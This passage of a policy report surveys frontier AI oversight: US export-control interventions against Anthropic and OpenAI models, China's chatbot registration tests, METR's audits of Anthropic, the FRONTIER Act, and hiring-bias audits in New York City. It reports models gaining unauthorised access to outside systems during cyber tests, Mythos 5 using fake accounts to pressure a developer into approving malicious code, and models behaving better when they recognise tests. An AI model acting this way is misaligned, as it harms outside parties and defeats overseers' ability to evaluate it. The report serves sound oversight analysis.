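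Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking what standards it used and why it had restricted Anthropic's models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that by early September a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. A large company that has read the rules can prepare for a review while it is still building a model, whereas a newcomer has to guess what they require. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House had still not released the document on 10 September.

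The administration then turned to the voluntary accord of 29 September, which involves no government clearance. Trump told reporters that it was "very hard" for outsiders to examine such complex models, and said the Justice Department, FBI and CIA would deal with misuse (Duball). He continued to oppose federal legislation. The accord left in place the powers Commerce had used in June.

### Whether this amounts to a licence

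ARI describes the June interventions as a de facto licensing scheme. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest version of this argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). It accepts that no single step created a licence, but argues that the steps together amounted to one. The government decided which customers could have a model early and when the public could have it, and its treatment of Anthropic showed other developers what could happen if they refused. The Center also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

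Reddy (2026) points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the framework's design adds to the pressure. Because the benchmark is secret, a developer must approach the government to find out whether its model is covered. Developers that take part also help choose the trusted partners, which gives them a commercial advantage. After what happened in June, Reddy thinks it unlikely that a developer would decline and bet that the government would not escalate.

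The administration says it approves nothing. In July, a White House official told CNBC that companies could choose whether to take part in tests and meetings, and that they alone decided when and how widely to release their models. The same CNBC story, carried in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited an unnamed source who expected companies to need explicit approval for their early partners in future. Lutnick also contradicted the official account when Fable returned, posting that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*.

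The critics' description is almost literally true of Anthropic's models, because the law required a licence for any foreign access and the company could not operate the models without breaking the law. For GPT-5.6, the description depends on an implied but credible threat, because OpenAI remained legally free to refuse. But a licensing scheme normally applies the same requirement to every company in a class, and the known interventions involved two developers. The administration had a discretionary veto, which is in one respect harder on developers than a licence, because a licence holder can find out what it must do to keep its permission.

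### China's registration scheme

China also avoids calling its scheme a licence, but a chatbot covered by the Interim Measures for generative AI, which seven agencies issued in 2023, cannot lawfully open to the public until the authorities accept its security assessment and filing.

A company that offers the public a chatbot based on its own model submits a filing to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. The office reviews the documents and may test the service, then passes the application to the CAC in Beijing. A company that builds an app on someone else's registered model goes through a simpler local procedure. The rules do not cover models that a company only develops or uses internally, so they do not require permission to train a model. The authorities can order the suspension of a service that breaks the rules.

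The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025, not counting apps that used the simpler procedure. It therefore registered roughly 400 services in 2025, or more than one a day.

A technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, set numerical requirements for meeting the general duties. It lists 31 risks. Eight concern "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion or damaging the country's image, and nine concern discrimination. The rest include violations of privacy and intellectual property, and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

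The applicant tests the service or hires someone to do so. It needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should not answer. To prevent a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything, a third test allows the service to refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of acceptable questions, including ones about China's political system and history. Reviewers also check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96 percent must be free of illegal or harmful content.

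These tests suit a regulator that wants to limit offensive or politically unwelcome answers. They could not be relied on to prevent a catastrophe, because a model could fail 100 of the 1,000 questions and still pass. Chinese policy addressed more serious dangers later, mostly through guidance. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee published in 2024 and expanded in 2025, covers cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. But it is not binding, and it did not add a pass mark for these dangers to the registration tests.

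Approval does not always depend only on the published numbers. In July 2024, the Financial Times reported that officials were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies with their own questions. An employee of one company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that the process took months. But the authorities can move faster when they want to. On 31 August 2023, 16 days after the Interim Measures took effect, Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public with official approval.

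### Comparing the two

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Chinese registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | After release | Before general release | Before public launch |
| Who decided | Commerce Secretary | White House offices and cabinet secretaries, after tests by Commerce | Provincial and national offices of the CAC |
| Legal basis | 2018 export control act and regulations | None cited | Interim Measures of 2023 |
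| Standard | Unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Unpublished | Published content tests, plus officials' own questions |
| Time to clearance | 18 days | 11 days from preview | Often months |
| Appeal | Narrow grounds in federal court | No formal decision to challenge | General administrative law |

China's published criteria are much clearer than those of the United States. A Chinese start-up can build a question bank and estimate its chances before applying, while an American developer cannot look up the level of hacking ability that would bring its model under review. There is a reasonable case for keeping some test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an enemy could learn what the government fears. Those reasons do not justify keeping the procedure, the grounds for refusal and the deadlines secret.

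The American decisions were faster, but they are a poor guide to how fast a regulator could work. Cabinet secretaries dealt personally with two companies, and no other applicants were waiting. China has handled hundreds of services a year by using a standard set of questions and sharing the work with provincial offices. An agency looking for signs that a model might deceive its evaluators could not process applications that way.

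Judicial review was weak in both countries. In China, a rejected company can in principle use general administrative law to ask for reconsideration or sue, but the courts are not independent of the Communist Party, and the company would be suing the agency that regulates the rest of its business. American courts are independent, but the exemption in export law left them little to review, and they had nothing to review once OpenAI agreed to the request. A company may also prefer to settle in three weeks rather than wait six months for a ruling, even if it expects to win.

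China openly uses its approval scheme for political control of content. It may also use approval for foreign policy. In June 2025, the Financial Times reported that an application by Apple and Alibaba to offer AI features on iPhones had stalled at the CAC during the trade dispute with the United States. In the United States, suspicion centres on the treatment of Anthropic. The Defense Department had designated the company a "supply chain risk" in February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) found no clear reason why Commerce had singled out its models. The government restricted OpenAI two weeks later, which counts against hostility to one company being the only motive. But outsiders cannot rule out favouritism without knowing the standard. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving one political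 party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other.

The American cases provide some evidence on how to design a statute. They show that a government can stop a closed model within hours and that a developer will quickly change its safeguards to get the model back. They also show that restricting access by nationality is impractical if the developer cannot identify its users, so a law should let the regulator limit access by customer or by function. David Sacks, who supports a light approach, warned that America would lose its lead in AI because of such restrictions, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Delays of two or three weeks are weak evidence for that fear, though a developer that cannot predict the next intervention may also invest less.

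Neither country's experience shows whether approval prevents catastrophes. Nobody knows what would have happened if Fable had stayed on sale or GPT-5.6 had launched without a preview, and China did not design its registration tests to measure such risks. The abuses that critics fear are a weaker objection to a statute with published grounds and prompt court review. The United States has not yet tried the hardest part of such a scheme, in which an agency refuses a model under a published standard and must then defend its evidence before a judge.

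## Auditing a frontier developer's safety and security

The developer holds most of the evidence a regulator would need to defend a refusal in court. An audit is one way to obtain it, because an auditor can examine confidential material and report on it to people who don't have access.

Frontier developers do not yet face compulsory audits, though METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's safety claims since 2025. METR wrote in a note on its role that it had "not intended to claim to have audited anything", but its reviews follow most of the steps of an audit and show where auditing is difficult.

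### The steps

The auditor and the developer first agree on which claims the audit will test. "Our models are safe" is too vague to test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as skill at acting without being noticed. Another is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. An auditor can ask what evidence supports each claim and how much of the argument still holds if one claim is wrong.

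The next choice is the standard to audit against, which may be a law, industry practice or the developer's own safety framework. This choice determines what passing the audit means. For example, if a framework requires one day of testing, a developer complies with that requirement by testing for one day.

An agreement sets out which documents, systems and staff the auditor can access, and whether the developer may redact the report or block its publication. The two sides should sign it before the work begins, because afterwards the developer will already know what it wants to hide.

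The auditor checks different kinds of evidence against each other. Suppose a developer claims that its security team reviews every request for access to model weights. The auditor can read the policy, interview a reviewer, check a sample of logged requests and try to get access without a review. The auditor may learn from the interview that staff ignore the policy, or may manage to get access without a review even though staff follow it. METR has used this last method on the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported similar results from a three-week exercise at OpenAI, which it ran with an employee of Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

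The developer usually sees a draft of the report so it can correct factual errors. The board or a regulator may receive the full version, while the public gets a summary or a redacted copy.

The last step is to check whether anything changed. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, one from February and a revised one from March. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report, on the automation of AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then issued an updated review that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and said it would publish another if the final text differed in ways that affected its opinion.

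### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fullest design for such audits. Several of its more than 40 authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI, which would gain business or influence if its recommendations were adopted. The paper's central argument, which does not depend on that interest, is that publication alone cannot create justified trust, because some important details are rightly confidential and most readers could not interpret them.

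The paper proposes that auditors cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. For each, auditors would check the company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

Auditors would examine the company as well as its models, for the same reasons that favour company-wide rules. A model might pass every test even if managers overrule the safety team whenever a launch is late. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to collectively cover digital systems, computing hardware and the company's decision-making.

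The paper also proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much an audit can establish. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to rely on the company's unverified claims.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What a reader can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly something about a particular system, if the company's information is right | Best current practice; proposed baseline for frontier AI |
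| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer company statements | Something about risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still | More confidence about the full range of systems and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to detect serious deception | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything material | Not yet feasible |

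If a developer ran a test, got an alarming result and left it out of the file it gave the auditor, an AAL-1 auditor might never learn that the test took place. At AAL-2, internal records or an interview might reveal it. Only an AAL-4 audit would justify concluding that no such result existed. A dishonest developer could therefore receive a clean report at the lower levels, which a headline such as "independent audit finds no problems" would obscure.

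Audit conclusions go out of date as developers change their models, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, and new releases and serious incidents as they occurred. They would use automated monitoring for what changes daily.

### What access allows an auditor to find

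Stephen Casper and colleagues made the best-known case for deep access in a 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a model questions and read its answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and internal calculations, and retrain it. The paper uses "outside-the-box" access to mean access to material about how the company built and tested the model, including training data, code and internal test results.

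An auditor who can only question a model can prove that it does something dangerous with a single bad answer, but finding no bad answers is much weaker evidence that it does not. An auditor with the weights can calculate how small changes in a prompt affect the answer and use this to search for attacks that a person would be unlikely to think of. They can also retrain the model, which can reveal abilities that the developer's safety training suppressed. If a little extra training makes a model explain how to produce a toxin it previously refused to discuss, the model probably already had the knowledge, and anyone who stole the weights could recover it in the same way.

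An auditor cannot learn from a model's weights what happened inside the company, though. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, it found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It discovered that set only while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An evaluator who could only question the model could not have found the January incident.

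Access to private documents can also expose differences between what a company tells the public and what it believes. In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was not false, but it was more reassuring than the company's internal analysis.

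Developers have a legitimate reason to limit access, since every auditor with sensitive material is another target for spies. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its infrastructure, although it believed they had not accessed anything sensitive. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a few members of the audit team inspect the most secret material on the developer's premises, and using AI tools to summarise or analyse some of it without showing it to the auditors. Using AI tools this way works only if the auditors can trust them, so the developer should not supply them.

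### METR's reviews of Anthropic in late 2026

METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August report, one in October and one in November. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review but did neither. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions after receiving the company's comments.

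Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training. They described the company's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. Their agreement gives little reassurance about later models, because the protection from limited abilities disappears as models improve.

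METR had much more to work with in November. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR also reviewed data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

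METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3.

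It also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If progress has doubled, AI's contribution would equal 80 percent of the old rate, and without it Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. The evidence for some acceleration is fairly strong, but the evidence for its size and cause is much weaker. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to work without them.

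Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to report that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another reviewer might have reached a different conclusion from the same material.

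A British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refusing to supply the full report or the missing information and accepting that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Some secrecy is defensible, since publishing a method for faster AI research could worsen the danger that METR was measuring. That justifies withholding the evidence from competitors, but it is a weaker reason to withhold it from a government body that can protect secrets.

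The second November document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Five days later, the company said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The filing does not show that METR's review changed Anthropic's mind, but investors and regulators could at least compare the two judgements.

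Anthropic began offering METR better terms before any of these three documents appeared, but too late for the October review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was starting to get "employee-like access". *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. A right to redact can still leave readers with a conclusion but little of the evidence for it, as happened with the November assessment.

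### What the law requires

Illinois passed the first US state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large developers to be audited every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

A federal bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the same month would go further. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would place two separate duties on companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations.

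| | Compliance audit | Independent assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| Question | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Are the framework, governance and safeguards adequate? |
| Who does the work | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | An organisation licensed by the Commerce Department |
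| Frequency | Every year | Continuing, with a report at least every six months |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days | The department and the developer at the same time |

The assessment is more demanding than the compliance audit, which a developer could pass by following a weak framework. The bill would limit this by having the department set minimum requirements for frameworks. Sending the assessment to the developer and the government at the same time also prevents the developer from softening it first.

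The bill deals with some of the problems in METR's November work. A developer would have to give auditors timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, although it could insist that they read sensitive material on its premises or take no notes. A licensed assessor would have to report any material limit on its access. The developer would have to give reasons for redactions in the published audit and send the department an unredacted copy.

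Its test of adequacy is less satisfactory. Under this test, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits exceed its expected losses from catastrophe. Suppose a model is expected to produce $100 billion in benefits but has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $50 billion, so on a simple comparison the model passes, but few people would accept a 1 in 20 chance of such a disaster. Much of the benefit would also go to the developer and its customers, while strangers would bear much of the loss. The assessor would have to estimate both the benefits and the risk, and nobody can estimate the risk precisely, for the reasons given two sections earlier.

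Congress has not passed the bill, and the assessments would start slowly even if it did. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have up to a year after the department first licensed an organisation able to take on the work.

### Who authorises the auditors

A law that requires audits also creates a market for bad ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, an applicant for an assessor's licence would have to explain its methods and show that it was independent of the AI industry and had qualified staff. An assessor could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. This gives assessors a good reason to look hard for faults, but it may also lead them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which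 would make the serious ones harder to spot.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the nonprofit that inspects the auditors of American public companies. Like that board, it would need government approval of its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would make the scheme voluntary. The government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, each of which could set its own standards and methods. As an incentive to join, developers certified by one of these bodies would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models. Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly and that competition between private bodies would show which methods work. Under California's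 SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, developers certified by a state-designated private body would similarly gain a defence against some claims for injury or property damage.

If certification costs $40 million a year, a developer that expects to pay $60 million in misuse claims will accept this bargain, while one that expects to pay $10 million will not. The scheme would therefore tend to attract developers whose models are often misused, which are the ones that most need supervision. If the certificate requires more care than a court would, the public gains protection before anyone is hurt. If it requires less, the developer can save money on precautions, and a victim of misuse loses the right to sue it.

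Competition makes the second outcome more likely, because developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient body. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this race to the bottom, but they depend on a government that can recognise a lax certifier. A main argument for private certification is that government lacks expertise, and recognising a lax certifier takes some of that same expertise. However, a government could check a handful of certifiers more easily than every model, and could learn from the differences between them.

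California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have auditors of AI systems enrol with a state agency and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Enrolment would identify the auditors to the state but would not establish that they are competent.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, and a code of practice sets out when outside evaluators should take part. In July 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, explains that evaluators should know both the field of risk and testing techniques, and be free from the provider's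 managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants generally welcomed the proposal but raised concerns, and the AI Office may still change its views. A score could be more useful than a simple licence, because a team might be excellent at testing for biological risks but poor at judging a company's finances or security.

### How audits go wrong

In most audits, the client chooses and pays the auditor. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for services other than auditing, and approved accounts that hid large debts. The collapse of both firms led Congress to create the accounting oversight board. The FRONTIER Act would forbid payments that depend on an audit's result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again would still have a reason to please the client.

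Letting a developer choose its auditor can do damage even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has a 70 percent chance of finding a serious flaw. A single compulsory audit would miss the flaw 30 percent of the time. If the developer can commission three independent audits and publish only the most favourable, the chance that at least one misses the flaw is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. Brundage and colleagues would use standard contract terms to prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They would also require auditors to disclose financial ties, impose waiting periods on people who move between auditing and industry, and look for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

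METR refuses payment, which removes one source of pressure but leaves others. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to the company, and no power that Anthropic could not take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under examination would normally have to step aside. METR's October review criticised much of Anthropic's reasoning, which is evidence that such ties do not make it uncritical. The objection about power is harder to answer, because Anthropic chose to let METR in and only a law could prevent it from changing its mind after an unwelcome report.

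A narrow scope can make an honest audit misleading. An auditor asked only about models on sale will miss a more capable one that the company uses for research. A reviewer who reads only the developer's risk report, as METR did in October, can detect a bad argument more easily than a missing fact. Auditors should therefore be able to widen the inquiry when something looks wrong, and they should state clearly what they did not examine.

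Auditing a company against its own standard creates a different problem, because the company can change the standard. In its August report, Anthropic announced updated thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may be justified, because thresholds written for older models go out of date. But an auditor who checks only for compliance with the current version would not object if the company had weakened the standard a week earlier. The auditor should compare the old and new standards and report whether the company would have passed both.

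Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could verify. Good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to pass them. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish more of their evidence, so that researchers can argue about it and develop standards. This is a strong objection to a general certificate of safety, but a weaker one to audits of narrower claims, such as whether a company tested a model before using it internally or reported every serious incident, because ordinary records can settle those.

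Qualified auditors are also scarce. Many have worked for the developers, have friends there or hope to be hired. Strict independence rules would exclude some of the most competent auditors, while lax rules would admit people with a stake in the result. Anthropic is spreading the work across METR, the biological-risk nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Such teams can combine skills that no single organisation has, provided one member is responsible for the overall conclusion.

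Finally, a model may behave better when it detects a test. During an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the reason. The cause could be better training, or the models could be detecting evaluations more often, and an auditor who sees only good behaviour cannot easily tell which.

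An auditor can need many more tests to detect misbehaviour if the model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of real tasks, but recognises a fraction *r* of tests and behaves well in those. The auditor will see misbehaviour in only *p*(1 − *r*) of the tests, and needs about 3/[*p*(1 − *r*)] tests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 tests when the model recognises none of them, and about 300,000 when it recognises 99 percent. If the model recognises every test, no number of tests will reveal the misbehaviour.

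Auditors can make tests more realistic, or examine the model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test. They can also study records of real use, where the model has less reason to think it is being tested. Developers are most reluctant to give this kind of access, because the records contain customers' private conversations and the company's unpublished research.

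## Auditing for discrimination and other ethical harms

Records of real use are just as important in an ethics audit, which looks for harms such as discrimination or privacy violations rather than catastrophic risks. A safety auditor may be searching for one dangerous answer among millions, but an auditor looking for discrimination has to compare how a system treats many people. Discrimination is rarely recognisable in a single decision, because a rejected applicant may have been less qualified.

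The auditor must also make choices that measurement cannot settle. One is the standard, which could be discrimination law, human rights or the company's own principles. Another is which groups to compare, since an audit that compares only men and women would not reveal that a hiring tool rejects almost everyone over 50. The auditor then needs a measurable proxy for a value such as equal treatment. One proxy is the share of each group that the tool selects. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists uncertainty about which fairness measure fits the case as a common obstacle for auditors. Because of these choices, two competent auditors can reach opposite conclusions about the same tool without either making a mistake.

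### The developer, the model and the application

Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, propose audits at three layers, each of which can detect different problems.

| Layer | What the auditor examines | What this can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The developer's procedures, records and division of responsibility | Careless collection of training data; nobody responsible for failures | Harm that appears only when people use a product |
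| Model | Performance, robustness, security, truthfulness and training data | Gaps in the data; worse results for some groups; leaks of personal information | Whether a difference is unjust in a particular use |
| Application | A product's purpose and its effects, before and after release | An unlawful purpose; unequal outcomes | The cause, if it lies in a model the auditor cannot inspect |

In the recruitment example, a governance auditor might discover that the frontier developer never checked its training data for bias, and a model auditor might find that the model associates engineering with men. Neither auditor would know whether the finished tool rejects too many women, which also depends on the small firm's instructions and the supermarket's managers. Mökander and colleagues therefore think auditors can best judge discrimination at the application layer, because what counts as unjust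 depends on context and differs between countries.

Under the proposal, governance, model and application audits would inform each other. The application auditor would use the model auditor's list of weaknesses to decide what to test, and records of harm from real use would go back to the developer. The proposal would make governance and model audits compulsory for every developer of large language models but use application audits more selectively. This is awkward because discrimination is easiest to see at the application layer, which would get the least regular scrutiny.

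### The impact ratio

American hiring audits usually rely on the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose the recruitment tool selects 80 of 200 men and 45 of 150 women:

- Men: 80 / 200 = 40%
- Women: 45 / 150 = 30%
- Impact ratio for women: 30% / 40% = 0.75

For a tool that gives scores, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Under the four-fifths rule, a convention from federal employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a practice disadvantages a group. The tool in the example has a ratio below 0.8.

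If the tool had selected three more women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8. Even if the tool treated men and women alike, a gap at least this large would appear about 5 percent of the time in a group of this size. With ten times as many applicants, chance would be very unlikely to produce a ratio this low.

The ratio also doesn't account for qualifications. Suppose the tool selects only qualified people, and it picks 45 women and 80 of the 100 qualified men. If 50 of the women are qualified, it picks 90 percent of them, a higher rate than for qualified men. If 90 of the women are qualified, it picks only half of them. The impact ratio is 0.75 in both cases.

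With 50 qualified women, the tool could equalise the selection rates only by rejecting more of the qualified men or by selecting unqualified women. Some definitions of fairness are incompatible in this way, and choosing between them is an ethical decision. An auditor who wants to take qualifications into account also needs a reliable record of who is qualified, but managers' past ratings may contain the bias the auditor is looking for.

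The number also does not determine whether a selection method is legal. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". An employer that falls below four-fifths can defend its selection method by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business, and an employer that meets the threshold can still lose a lawsuit. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes, but applicants can still sue.

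### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by race and sex every year. Employers must also publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer does not violate it by publishing a ratio of 0.3 and continuing to use the tool.

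Employers also decide whether the law covers them. It applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other criterion, or is used to overrule other evidence, including a manager's judgement. Whether an employer needs an audit therefore depends on how it uses the software.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) tested how much an applicant could learn under this law. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

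These low numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the law does not cover its use of one. It might still be looking for an auditor, have sent its notices by email, or have hidden an unfavourable report. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Most of the sample came from a list of employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of jobs well.

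The published audits contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8, but employers had a reason to withhold bad results. The maximum fine for failing to publish is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. In related interviews, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below the four-fifths line and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began. Wright and colleagues could not establish why it was taken down or how common such cases were.

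Even a published ratio can be misleading. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 bias audits and found that missing information about applicants could often hide ratios below 0.8. Suppose a tool selects 80 of 200 men and 50 of 150 women, for a ratio of 0.83, but another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If 30 of these were women and the tool rejected them all, while it selected 8 of the 20 men, the true ratio would be 0.69. The city's rules also let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data, which mostly affected Indigenous applicants.

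The rules also do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. A tool with a ratio of 0.9 could be part of a hiring process with a much lower ratio if managers reject a larger share of the women it recommends than of the men.

In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller called the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective". The city department responsible had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The staff also made test complaints to the city's helpline. 75 percent of the calls never reached the department,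 and the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer instead.

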